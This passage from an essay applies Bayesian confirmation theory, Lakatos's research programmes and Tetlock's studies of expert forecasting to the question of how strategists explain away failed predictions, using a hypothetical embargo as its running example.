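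Dorling also tested whether his result depended on the theory starting out more probable than the auxiliary. He swapped their starting probabilities, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9. The theory fell only to 0.56, while the auxiliary fell to 0.067. He concluded that the less probable assumption does not always take the blame, and that it matters more how well the alternatives to each assumption explain the result. People who defend a strategy by saying how well established it is may therefore do better to show that the failure surprised their critics as much as it surprised them.

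### What the formula leaves out

Strevens's formula treats a failure as showing only that h and a are not both true. But a failure usually comes with details, which may suggest which of the two is false. Suppose the neighbour launches ten missiles in a month, which critics of the embargo had not expected either. Suppose also that this is fifty times more likely if an auxiliary has failed, probably because a third state is sending engines, than if all the auxiliaries hold, and that the truth of the core claim makes no further difference. Then s is 1/50, as it was for the moon, and the planners' confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.69, far less than it would have fallen after a single launch.

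Brandon Fitelson and Andrew Waterman criticised Strevens on this point in 2005, arguing that his simplification is much stronger than it looks. The formula gives the whole effect of the evidence only if the observed result is exactly as likely when h is false as when h is true and an auxiliary has failed. In the ten-missile case, these two probabilities are very different. Strevens replied that he had meant to isolate only the part of the evidence's effect on h that comes from refuting the combination of h and a. Gershman reports that Strevens had already noted this limit in 2001, and thinks the exceptions are probably rare.

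Exceptions are probably common in strategy, because observers learn so much about how a policy failed. The formula fits best when the evidence shows only whether a dated prediction came true, such as "the programme had not ended by 31 December". Anyone who also knows what the neighbour did during those two years should use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each of those events was under each explanation. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper that compares the two models, finds Dorling's preferable. His model can handle the ten missiles, but it needs more numbers that somebody has to guess.

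The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to those guesses in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996). She calls Dorling's exercise a homework problem in which one takes a case where scientists blamed an auxiliary and finds probabilities that justify them. She points out that scientists who held the same degrees of belief, but with the theory and the auxiliary exchanged, would reach the opposite verdict, so the calculation cannot show which verdict is right. Dorling's verdict survived his own swap because he exchanged only the starting probabilities and left the 1/50 unchanged. Howson and Urbach thought the method's success in reproducing real episodes showed that the Bayesian model is "essentially correct", but Mayo argues that it shows only that somebody can always find suitable numbers.

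Mayo also distinguishes having good reason to think an auxiliary is false from lacking good reason to think it true. Dorling's figure of 0.003 describes the first situation, but Mayo thinks the moon's motion alone put scientists only in the second. In her view, they should not have blamed the auxiliary until a test had shown that tidal friction was responsible. She also thinks that a scientist who defended an auxiliary by citing personal degrees of belief would be told to find evidence.

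She is right that the arithmetic does not find the error, since multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 does not show whether smugglers crossed the mountains. But a ministry has to decide whether to impose the next embargo even if nobody can test the auxiliaries, and withholding judgment does not help it decide. The consistency check also avoids part of her objection, because it uses only numbers that the strategists supplied before the result. Although it cannot show that 0.9 was a sensible number, it can show that someone who said 0.9 and 0.8 in January, and says 0.9 again after the launch with no new evidence about the auxiliaries, has contradicted himself.

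### When resistance is rational

Gershman applies the same mathematics to ordinary thinking. He argues that a perfectly rational person could hold stubborn beliefs, but would need a strong prior belief in the central hypothesis and a tendency to think of auxiliary hypotheses that make the awkward observation very likely. Psychologists often explain the same stubbornness by motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true.

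Strevens's formula assumes that if h is true and a is false, the failure was certain to happen. But a can be false in many ways, and some of them would not have led to failure. If the ruling group's losses were slightly smaller than the planners expected, the embargo might still have worked. Gershman identifies two conditions that together make the assumption reasonable. Sparsity means that only a few alternative auxiliaries have any real probability, and determinism means that each plausible alternative makes the observed result almost certain. When both hold, the evidence rules out the alternatives that do not fit, and the few that remain fully explain the failure. These may look like ad hoc excuses even though the reasoning behind them is sound.

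Some evidence suggests that people do think this way. In one experiment, four-year-olds saw a cause that produced its effect only some of the time, and they inferred that something hidden was blocking it rather than that the cause was unreliable. Adults also seem to prefer explanations that leave little to chance. The evidence for sparsity is more mixed. One study of causal judgments found a preference for near-determinism but not for sparsity, while other experiments suggest that people use both.

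A later experiment changed people's auxiliary beliefs directly. Participants played prospectors choosing between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. In one part, they were told that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and in another, that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. They never learned when this had happened. As the Bayesian model predicts, participants learned less from finding rocks in the bandit condition than in the tycoon condition, because the bandit gave them another explanation for bad results. A strategist's opponents also interfere, so some discounting of failure is reasonable. But unlike the bandit, who interfered on a fixed share of trials, a real opponent may interfere every time. If rivals always find a way to supply an embargoed state, a planner should expect them to do it next time too.

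Gershman does not claim that the Bayesian analysis is the right standard of reasoning, and he says that whether people are rational in this way is an unresolved empirical question. Motivated reasoning could explain many of the same observations. To test his account, researchers would first have to measure which hypotheses people consider, how probable they find each one, and how strongly each one predicts the evidence. Nobody had done this systematically when he wrote.

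Strategies do not meet his two conditions well. A failed embargo has many possible explanations, such as smuggling, a good harvest or an election abroad, and few of them make failure certain. A ruler with a good harvest might still have given in. Suppose the programme had a 70 per cent chance of continuing if the core claim was true and an auxiliary failed, and a 95 per cent chance if the core claim was false. Planners who began with a probability of 0.7 for the core claim should then lower it to 0.41 instead of 0.48, so the formula leaves them slightly too confident.

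Strategic claims are also rarely deterministic, which helps the planners. Most people who believe in embargoes think that a well-run one usually works. If it works 80 per cent of the time when the core claim and all the auxiliaries are true, the launch no longer rules out that combination. With this change alone, the planners' confidence should fall to 0.55. With both changes, it should fall to 0.50, close to the simple formula's result.

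A defender might reply that embargoes depend on far more than four assumptions. Suppose there are twenty, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all twenty hold is then only 0.36, and a believer whose confidence in the theory was 0.9 should still have a confidence of 0.85 after the embargo fails. This position is coherent and may sometimes be correct, but the believer could not have given the embargo more than about a one in three chance of success at the start.

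## Lakatos's test for telling a repair from a rescue

Anyone who keeps a core claim after a failed prediction has to change something else. Probability shows how far their confidence should fall, but not whether the change was a good one. The embargo's defenders can blame a third state for buying the ore, much as astronomers blamed an unseen planet for the unexpected orbit of Uranus. The astronomers were right, and Imre Lakatos wanted a way to tell such discoveries from excuses. He thought this required judging a series of changes over time, and that one failure could not settle the matter.

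Lakatos fled his native Hungary after the 1956 uprising and taught at the London School of Economics until he died in 1974. He had been a Stalinist as a young man but became a determined opponent of Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he wanted a test that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science, so he designed it partly with political theories in mind.

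### Research programmes

Lakatos started from the historical fact that scientists rarely abandon a theory just because an observation contradicts it, which is awkward for Popper. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1969) therefore separated refuting a theory from rejecting it. The planets' elliptical orbits contradicted Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carry them round the sun, but scientists gave up that theory only when they had Newton's. Mercury's orbit later contradicted Newton's theory, but scientists kept that theory until they had Einstein's. Lakatos agreed with Duhem that a refutation does not show scientists what to revise.

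Lakatos called a series of theories that share a core a research programme. His main example in *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978) is Newton's physics. Its hard core is the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Its protective belt includes hundreds of assumptions about things like how the atmosphere bends light and how many planets there are.

Lakatos thought each programme had two heuristics, or guides to solving problems. The negative heuristic is to change the belt and leave the core alone when a prediction fails. The positive heuristic is a plan for improving the belt. Newton first worked out the motion of one planet, treated as a point, around a fixed sun. He then let both move around their common centre of gravity, added more planets, and treated them as solid balls. He knew that each model was too simple before he compared it with the sky, and he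 knew what to add next. The embargo's planners would have a similar plan if they had decided beforehand to deal with smuggling, then with other states' trade, and then with the ruling group's savings. Otherwise they can only react to the latest failure.

Lakatos judged a research programme by what it gains from changing its protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses. He did not object to shielding the core, since every programme does that. "All theories, in this sense, are born refuted and die refuted", he said. For example, when Newton published his theory, everyone knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. A change to the belt is theoretically progressive if the amended theory predicts something new, and empirically progressive if observers then confirm some of the new predictions. A programme must meet both conditions to count as progressive. If its changes only absorb failures,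 it is degenerating.

Edmond Halley gave Newton's programme one of its best results. From a short stretch of a comet's observed path, he calculated that it would return around the end of 1758, and it did, after he and Newton had died. Lakatos contrasted this with Marxism. Besides the failed prediction about workers' living standards, Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised society, and socialist states to have no conflicts of interest with each other. Instead, the revolution came in Russia, and the Soviet Union quarrelled with China. Lakatos complained that Marxists made up their explanations for all of this after the event.

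### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed so far from its calculated path that some astronomers wondered whether gravity behaved differently at great distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that there were no planets beyond Uranus. Each calculated where another planet would have to be to cause the deviations. In September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, searched where Le Verrier had told him to and found Neptune on the first night, within one degree of the predicted place.

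In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point of its orbit closest to the sun was shifting about 38 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory allowed (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). He again kept the law and proposed that unseen matter was orbiting between Mercury and the sun. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then wrote to him that he had seen a small dark body cross the sun that March. Le Verrier visited him and accepted the body as a new planet, which became known as Vulcan.

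Le Verrier later calculated that Vulcan might cross the sun in March 1877, but observers saw nothing. Two American astronomers thought they had seen it during the eclipse of 1878, but other searchers could not confirm it. Eclipse photographs from the early twentieth century showed no such planet. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's motion by replacing Newton's law.

In 1859, Le Verrier's success with Neptune was a good reason to trust him, because he was making the same kind of inference from the same kind of evidence. He did notice one warning sign himself. A single planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been visible during eclipses, so he thought a swarm of small bodies more likely. But a swarm would also be harder to find, which made his proposal harder to refute.

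Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a hypothesis can be ad hoc. It may have no new consequences, it may have new consequences that nobody confirms, or it may have confirmed new consequences but no place in the programme's own plan. Vulcan was ad hoc in the second way. The hypothesis was mistaken, but Le Verrier was not making an excuse, because he had told other astronomers where and when to look.

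Changes like this can continue for as long as people can think of new ones, as Lakatos showed with an invented story. A planet strays from its path, and a physicist proposes that an unseen planet, too small for existing telescopes, is responsible. A larger telescope finds nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Any of these searches might have produced a triumph for Newton's theory. If they all fail, people forget the episode instead of counting it as a refutation.

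### Popper's rule and Albert's "immunising"

Popper had proposed a simpler rule in 1934. A new auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the whole system of theory and assumptions easier to falsify. Neptune and Vulcan both satisfy this rule because each gave astronomers something more to look for. The embargo's defenders would break it by redefining "ending" the missile programme as slowing it. People can apply Popper's rule as soon as the change is made, without waiting for confirmation, so it cannot distinguish Neptune, which astronomers found, from Vulcan, which they did not.

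The German philosopher Hans Albert, who followed Popper in most things, wrote of "immunising" a theory against experience. He applied the idea to economics in the 1960s. According to the law of demand, people buy less of a good when its price rises, other things being equal. If the "other things" include people's tastes, and nobody has said how to observe a change in tastes, an economist can explain any rise in purchases after a price rise by saying that tastes changed, and the law rules out nothing. Popper later borrowed Albert's word for the evasions that Popper himself had complained about.

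Supporters of an embargo immunise their theory when they blame the embargo's failure on circumstances that nobody named in advance. Lakatos was more lenient than Albert or Popper, since he let people decide to protect a programme's hard core from refutation as long as they could show that the rest of the programme was producing discoveries.

### The dispute over the balance of power

The best-known attempt to apply Lakatos's test to strategic thought was a debate among political scientists about alliances. Realism explains international politics by the struggle of states for power and security. Kenneth Waltz, its most influential theorist in the late twentieth century, argued in 1979 that because states have no authority above them, they tend to balance, meaning they arm or form alliances against the strongest state. Joining the stronger side instead is called bandwagoning. Governments rely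 on claims like these when they expect a conqueror to provoke a coalition or fear that one defeat will make their allies change sides.

Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argued that research on Waltz's claim was degenerating. He objected to changes that three sets of sympathetic scholars had made:

- Stephen Walt studied alliances, mainly in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and found that states did usually balance, but against the state that threatened them most and not the most powerful one. If power were what mattered, so many states would not have joined the United States against the weaker Soviet Union. Walt called his "balance of threat" a refinement of the older theory.
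- Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder dealt with the 1930s, when the powers that might have stopped Hitler failed to combine. They argued that in a world of several great powers, states either tie themselves to reckless allies, as before 1914, or leave the resisting to others ("buck-passing"), as before 1939. Leaders tie themselves to allies when they think that attackers have the military advantage, and pass the buck when they think that defenders do.
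- Randall Schweller argued that bandwagoning is more common than balancing, because states often join the stronger side for profit. But he also widened the definition. For Walt, bandwagoning meant siding with the source of danger, whereas Schweller counted any opportunistic siding with the stronger state.

Vasquez thought these scholars had given new names to evidence against Waltz and then counted it in realism's favour. If states balance against power, Waltz is right. If they balance against threats, pass the buck or join the stronger side, some other realist is right. He compared this to a bet of "heads, I win; tails, you lose". He thought each author was doing what researchers in an established school normally do, and he criticised the collective result rather than anyone's scholarship.

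The historian Paul Schroeder, a critic of realism, reviewed European politics from 1648 to 1945 and found that states often hid from a threat or joined the stronger side. Many left the first coalition against revolutionary France after 1793, although Waltz's theory implies they should have stayed. In a 1995 response, Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman pointed out that Waltz expected balancing to go wrong sometimes when there are several great powers, and that other realists never expected it to be the usual behaviour. They conceded that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for Waltz but added, citing Lakatos, that only a better theory can displace an existing one. Vasquez replied that on their account almost nothing could count against realism except states putting other states' interests before their own.

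The scholars Vasquez had criticised answered in the same issue of the journal. Waltz said that Vasquez had distorted Lakatos, that a theory should explain and need not predict, and that test results are always open to question because facts and theories depend on each other. In a later foreword, quoted on the international relations website E-IR, Waltz praised Lakatos because he "demolishes the notion that one can test theories by pitting them against facts". Lakatos did reject the idea that facts alone can refute a theory, but he also required new predictions and some confirmation of them, which Waltz's praise leaves out.

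Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, called Lakatos's model flawed and said that Vasquez's version of it would justify abandoning most of social science. He also complained that Vasquez had ignored relevant work and misdescribed his own. Schweller, in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, argued that the recent research refined Waltz's claim without refuting it, which is hard to reconcile with his finding that bandwagoning is more common than balancing. Christensen and Snyder (1997), in *Progressive Research on Degenerate Alliances*, accepted Lakatos's criteria and claimed to meet them. They said their theory explained more than Waltz's, stayed simple, did not contradict its core, and had worked in new domains.

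The changes differ in how well they meet the test. Walt's yields predictions that Waltz's theory does not, namely that a weak but aggressive neighbour will provoke alliances and that a powerful state that seems harmless may not. In 1988 he tested it on a second region, using the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and reported that it held there too. This is the kind of test Vasquez asked for, on evidence other than the evidence that prompted the change, although Walt ran it himself on events that historians already knew about.

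Christensen and Snyder's theory is also specific enough to be wrong, but the two world wars cannot test it because the theory was built to explain them. Vasquez doubted that it explained even these cases, since Britain hesitated more about going to war in 1914 than in 1939. Christensen's 1997 extension to European alliances since 1865 is a better test, but scholars have to judge what leaders believed about attack and defence, and they could make those judgments fit the theory. Schweller's claim has the weakest case, because some of the extra bandwagoning he found comes from his wider definition of the term.

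Vasquez's complaint is strongest against the label "realism". Each of these theories can fail, but a school that includes all of them can claim almost any outcome as a success. A ministry can get into the same position if one official expects an embargo to work by impoverishing the ruling group, another by angering the public and a third by frightening other states. The claim that pressure works will then survive nearly anything that happens. It helps to record which official made which claim.

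About twenty years later, in letters about a new critique of balancing research, Fiammenghi was still asking scholars to refine Waltz's hypotheses so that evidence could falsify them. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, urged the field to study balancing separately from the debate over realism. That would at least keep people from treating a finding about alliances as a verdict on realism as a whole.

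### How long to wait, and what counts as new

Lakatos's friend and critic Paul Feyerabend made the best-known objection in 1970. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover, so the test is of no practical use without a time limit. But any limit is arbitrary, because the programme's defenders can always ask for more time.

An example from chemistry supports Lakatos. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that the atoms of every element weigh a whole number of times as much as a hydrogen atom. Chlorine's measured weight was about 35.5, and chemists treated the theory as refuted for most of the century. Physicists later discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. A prediction of Waltz's theory is similarly unresolved. He wrote in 2000 that states would one day restore the balance of power that the Soviet collapse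 had upset, but that his theory could not predict when.

Lakatos accepted much of this. He thought that a person could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they admitted its poor record. He added that editors might fairly refuse to publish such a person's papers, and foundations might refuse to fund their work. The same reasoning makes sense for a ministry, where an official may go on believing in embargoes without the treasury having to keep paying for them.

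Philosophers also disagree about what makes a prediction new. On the strictest view, a predicted fact is new only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Mercury's motion would then give Einstein's theory no support, because astronomers had known about it for more than fifty years. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact can count as new if the theorist did not adjust the theory to fit it. By that standard, Mercury's motion strongly supports Einstein's theory. Lakatos later accepted Zahar's view.

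Zahar's version suits strategy better, since the most useful evidence is often old. An official who blames smugglers after the launch could test that explanation on last year's port records. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether the official had already seen the records, and a strict rule about dates avoids that problem. A reasonable compromise is to accept old records if someone else holds them and the official writes down the prediction before asking to see them.

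The hardest problem for a strategist is how late the verdict comes. Astronomers took 56 years to replace the Vulcan hypothesis, but a government has to decide about an embargo at the next budget. The principle that only a better theory can displace a theory does not help much either, because a government can lift an embargo without having anything better, whereas physicists cannot calculate orbits without a theory of gravitation. But if the missiles still worry the government, it will need another policy, which will also rest on a theory, perhaps a worse one.

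### Three questions for a strategy

A ministry cannot wait for Lakatos's verdict, but it can use the parts of his test that do not depend on the final result. Whenever someone changes an assumption to explain a failure, others can ask:

1. Does the changed assumption have consequences of its own, apart from the failure it explains?
2. Did its supporters state those consequences before they saw the evidence?
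3. Does the change alter what the strategist does?

The table applies the questions about consequences and action to four explanations that the embargo's defenders might give after the launch.

| Explanation | What else should be true | What the ministry should do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers carried oil across the mountains | Fuel stays cheap in the neighbour's border towns | Close the passes, or stop counting on an oil shortage |
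| A third state bought the ore | Ore ships unload in that state's ports | Bargain with the buyer, or give up the embargo |
| The ruling group lived on its savings | Its foreign accounts are shrinking | Freeze the accounts, or set a new date |
| The pressure is working beneath the surface | Nothing in particular | Nothing |

The explanations about smugglers, ore and savings could all be false, but someone can check each within weeks or months. Nobody can check the claim about pressure beneath the surface, and believing it gives people no reason to act differently.

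Timing matters because it is easy to find consequences of a hypothesis once the facts are known. An official who learns that fuel is cheap in the border towns can always say that smuggling would produce this. If he predicted cheap fuel before anyone checked the price, he risked being wrong.

Scientists have less need to ask whether people act on their explanations, although Lakatos's positive heuristic is close to that question. A minister who blames smugglers for an embargo's failure but sends no more patrols either does not believe the explanation or does not much want the embargo to work. But if a distant war doubled the price of ore for two years, the ministry may have good reason to repeat the embargo unchanged. It should then say when it expects a result now that prices have fallen.

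Walt's change to realism does better on this question than Vasquez's criticism suggests. If states balance against power, a very strong state can do little to prevent a hostile coalition, but if they balance against threats, it can avoid one by restraint. A government that believed Walt would therefore behave differently from one that believed Waltz.

An explanation can pass all three questions and still be wrong. Le Verrier's Vulcan hypothesis had consequences, he stated them in advance, and astronomers looked where he suggested, but the planet did not exist. Passing therefore means that an explanation deserves another test, and the ministry still has to record how the tests turn out. Suppose it closes the mountain passes, then buys off the third state, then freezes the accounts, and the missiles keep flying. Each repair was sensible, but every prediction failed, so Lakatos would call the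 series degenerating.

Critics of embargoes should face the same questions. If the neighbour had given up its missiles on time, a critic might have said that it had run out of money for reasons unrelated to trade. Before anyone opens the neighbour's accounts, that critic should say what they would show if this were true.

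## How failed predictions are explained away, and how often experts do it

People who defend a failed strategy tend to use the same few explanations, whatever the strategy was. Most of these explanations change one part of the prediction (the action, the circumstances, the outcome or the date), and the rest change the standard for judging the result. The table lists eight, each with an example of what the embargo's defenders might say after the missile launch.

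| Explanation | What it changes | What the embargo's defenders might say |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody really tried the strategy | The action | The government let too many ships through |
| The conditions did not hold | The circumstances the theory requires | The ruler would have lost power by giving way |
| An outside event intervened | The assumption that nothing else important would change | A rebellion made the ruler want missiles more |
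| The result is late | The date | The programme will end next year |
| It nearly happened | The line between success and failure | The ruler's council rejected a deal by one vote |
| It happened in another form | The outcome | The neighbour kept its missiles but let inspectors disable them |
| Things would have been worse otherwise | The comparison | Without the embargo there would be twice as many missiles |
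| The mistake was on the safe side | The standard for judging the decision | Doing nothing would have been a greater risk |

Each explanation needs its own kind of evidence.

### Blaming the action or the circumstances

Defenders can fairly say that nobody tried the strategy if the government did much less than the plan called for. Customs records will show, for example, whether officers inspected every ship as planned or only one in five. But a weak attempt should usually have had at least a weak effect. If partial enforcement did not raise prices in the neighbour's shops at all, defenders need to explain why full enforcement would have done so. If they say that pressure works only above some threshold, they should say where it is.

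The claim that the conditions did not hold is strongest when defenders named the conditions in advance and other people can check them without knowing the result. Galen, a physician to Rome's emperors, wrote that all who drink his remedy recover except those it does not help, who die, and concluded "that it fails only in incurable cases" (quoted from *Superforecasting* in Slate Star Codex, 2016). The only sign that a patient was incurable was that the patient died. A ministry reasons the same way if it decides that the ruler could not have backed down only because he did not. It would have a better case if analysts who had not yet heard about the launch agreed that he was trapped.

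An outside event is a good excuse if it had nothing to do with the embargo and was serious enough to change the ruler's decision. A rebellion in the embargo's second year, for example, would be a more credible excuse if the ruler's circle had been pressing him for a deal and stopped when the fighting began, or if rulers who faced similar rebellions without an embargo also wanted missiles. Pointing to an event proves little by itself, because something disruptive often happens. If ten kinds of disruptive event each have an independent one in ten chance of occurring within two years, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. A careful forecaster would have allowed for that when predicting success.

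### Changing the date or the outcome

Asking for more time is reasonable when the theory describes a slow process and the early steps have happened. An embargo that works through the ruling group should first reduce that group's income and then lead its members to complain, so complaints in the third year would support a request for more time.

Planners who keep asking for more time should become less confident in the core claim as the failures continue. On their earlier numbers, two years of failure lower their confidence from 0.7 to 0.48. Suppose they also thought that the programme had a 90 per cent chance of ending within four years if the claim was true, and no chance if it was false. Four years of failure should then lower their confidence to 0.19. Planners who set new deadlines and stay as confident as before are no longer counting the time that has passed as evidence.

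Near misses are harder to judge, since nobody can observe an event that almost happened. The best evidence is a record of a decision that could have gone either way, such as minutes of the council's vote. Even a one-vote defeat supports the theory only if the members who voted for the deal did so because of the embargo. Anyone who counts near misses should also discount narrow successes. If the council had accepted the deal by one vote, supporters of the embargo would have to concede that the embargo almost failed.

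Defenders who say that the prediction came true in another form need to show that the substitute serves the original purpose and came about through the mechanism they described. The embargo's planners have arguably got what they wanted if the neighbour lets inspectors disable its missiles in return for trade, but not if it merely stops parading them. A sceptic can ask whether the government would have imposed the embargo if it had expected only the substitute result.

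### Changing the comparison or the standard

A policy can do good without reaching its goal, so it is often sensible to ask whether things would have been worse without it. But the planners predicted that the programme would end, and they should admit that it did not before arguing about its size. They then need evidence of what the neighbour would have done without the embargo. If its production plan from before the embargo called for 200 missiles and its factories built 60, they have a strong case. Without such evidence, the claim that things would have been worse fits almost any outcome, because people can always imagine something worse.

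Saying that a mistake was on the safe side defends the decision more than the forecast. Suppose officials see a 90 per cent chance that a neighbouring country will attack within a year. The government spends 1 billion on defences, and no attack comes. If an attack would have cost the undefended country 20 billion, and the defences would have prevented the whole loss, the spending was worthwhile at any probability above 5 per cent. The decision may therefore have been right even if 90 per cent was a poor estimate. The argument also requires that the cautious choice was the less harmful mistake, which is not obvious for an embargo that impoverishes a whole population.

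### Tetlock's studies of experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has done the best-known research on how experts use these explanations. His interest began in the 1980s, when he saw political advisers on the left and right rationalise their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", meaning that events did not correct the advisers.

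In a 1998 paper, he examined how experts treat historical events that nearly went the other way. One theory he asked about was the balance-of-power theory that Waltz defended, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. He presented scenarios that conflicted with it. In one, Hermann Göring keeps the German air force concentrated on British airfields and radar stations, and Germany wins the Battle of Britain. The experts rated whether Göring could have done this, whether it would have led to victory, and whether the victory would have changed world history substantially.

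Experts who believed in the theory were more sceptical on all three points. They rarely denied that events could have started differently. They most often replied that the change would not have mattered much in the long run, a claim that protects the theory and is almost impossible to check.

This does not prove that they were biased, because some may have believed the theory after studying such scenarios and finding them implausible. Tetlock therefore measured the experts' "need for closure", a preference for quick and settled answers, by asking how far they agreed with statements such as "I usually make important decisions quickly and confidently". He also asked them whether the twentieth century had to be as violent as it was, and scored their answers from 1 to 7 on how well they combined opposing causes. The two measures gave similar results. Experts with a high need for closure defended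 their theories more, which suggests that temperament played a part as well as knowledge of history.

Tetlock (2002) also studied experts whose forecasts had failed. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he reports following their reactions as events seemed to confirm or refute their conditional forecasts, which said what would happen if certain conditions held.

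In 1988, some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. When it lost power instead, they said the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Others expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher. They later said it would have if two exceptional people, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela, had not been leading the two sides.

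Experts who had been more confident used more defences. Those who strongly defended a failed forecast tended to stay confident in their original view, while the others tended to become less confident. Tetlock warned against dismissing the defences as excuses, since each could be correct in a particular case. For example, the coup did happen, and a different result might have brought years of repression. But the experts who mentioned it had forecast a trend and were now defending that forecast with a single event they had not predicted.

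Thinking about what nearly happened can also make people less dogmatic. In a 2001 study with Richard Ned Lebow, Tetlock asked experts to estimate, for each day of the Cuban missile crisis, how likely it was to end in violence. Experts who had first considered ways the crisis could have gone wrong thought violence remained possible for longer. But when experts imagine many detailed scenarios, the probabilities they assign to the alternatives can add up to well over 100 per cent. Experts with a low need for closure were especially prone to this error.

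### Hedgehogs, foxes and unequal learning

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a 20-year study of political forecasts. Using labels from an essay by Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes forecast better than hedgehogs, though the average expert did little better than random guessing.

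LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review that shares the book's title, lists seven defences that the experts used:

1. The test of the forecast was logically flawed.
2. An unlikely outside shock intervened.
3. The forecast almost came true.
4. The forecast was right but the timing was wrong.
5. The future is hopelessly unpredictable.
6. It was the right mistake to make, given the stakes.
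7. It was just bad luck.

Most of these have a counterpart among the eight explanations above. The two exceptions are the appeals to bad luck and to an unpredictable future, which leave the content of the prediction unchanged but make it less certain after the event. Bad luck is a fair excuse if the forecaster allowed for it. Someone who gave outcomes a 60 per cent chance should expect to be wrong in four out of ten such forecasts, while someone who said 95 per cent can use the excuse about once in twenty. An expert who thinks the future is hopelessly unpredictable had a reason not to make a confident forecast.

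Tetlock compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule said they should. This required knowing how likely each outcome would be if the expert's own view was right and if a rival view was right. When their forecasts failed, hedgehogs made only 19 per cent of the prescribed change and foxes made 59 per cent. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80 per cent and foxes 60 per cent. *Expert Political judgment*, a separate summary of Tetlock's book by Collins, gives the same figures for failures and adds that hedgehogs sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

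Both groups changed their minds too little, but foxes responded about equally to success and failure, while hedgehogs responded four times as strongly to success as to failure. Suppose an expert gives a theory a probability of 0.6, and each correct forecast should double the odds on the theory while each wrong one should halve them. The expert then makes six forecasts, alternately correct and wrong, starting with a correct one. Someone who followed Bayes' rule exactly would finish back at 0.6. Someone who moved by the foxes' average percentages would finish at 0.58, and someone who moved by the hedgehogs' would finish at 0.83, much surer of the theory after being wrong half the time.

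Tetlock also checked whether hedgehogs would score as well as foxes if their excuses were taken into account. Extra credit for difficult questions helped both groups, so it did not close the gap. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses, but the credit had to be implausibly large to make them equal to foxes. Hedgehogs also did not allow their rivals to use the near-miss defence, which is a good reason to distrust their judgment of which of their own near misses were real, even if some were.

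The experts also remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate, and hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Experts who remember predicting roughly what happened see no failure to explain away.

Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that many of the judgments in the study were probably made with little thought, with no serious stakes and no risk of public shaming. Officials with a policy to run might think harder before they forecast, but they would also have more to lose by admitting a mistake, so it is unclear whether the study overstates or understates how much officials explain away.

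### Cochrane's defence of the hedgehogs

The economist John Cochrane's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011) argues that Tetlock tested the wrong skill. Tetlock was mainly interested in unconditional forecasts, which say what will happen next. Economists mostly try to make conditional forecasts, such as how much less people will work if the government raises their taxes. This objection matters particularly for strategy because every strategy rests on a conditional forecast.

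A person can be good at forecasting events but bad at predicting the effects of an intervention, or the reverse. Cochrane's example is the yield curve, which compares interest rates on short-term and long-term debt. Its slope helps forecast recessions, but a government could not prevent a recession by changing the slope, just as forcing weather forecasters to predict sun would not make the weekend sunny.

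Cochrane thought that good conditional forecasts come from "hedgehogs", who reason from a few simple principles, and that "foxes", who mix many perspectives, end up muddled. His example was Milton Friedman, who said in 1968 that continued inflation would not reduce unemployment and would lead to stagflation, in which prices rise while the economy stagnates. Friedman was right, and Cochrane thought the foxes around him missed it. Cochrane also thought American foreign policy was full of failed predictions about cause and effect, but that the few people who got it right were hedgehogs.

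Tetlock and the writer Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that Cochrane's idea was worth testing but would be very hard to test. To score a forecast of the form "if the government adopts this policy, expect that outcome", someone has to decide whether the government adopted the policy as the forecaster intended. If it adopted something close to the policy and the outcome did not follow, the forecaster has "a lot of wiggle room".

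They also gave two empirical reasons for doubt. First, there was almost no evidence that experts are any better or worse at predicting changes of policy or government than at predicting the results of those changes. Second, there was considerable evidence that people become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. For example, people may rate mass drowning from a dam collapse in California as more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, even though the first can't be more likely than the second.

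Their point about policy changes does not answer Cochrane's argument, because a conditional forecaster does not have to say how likely the policy is. Their point about combinations is stronger, because the embargo's mechanism has several steps, and a persuasive story about them can make the whole sequence seem more likely than it is.

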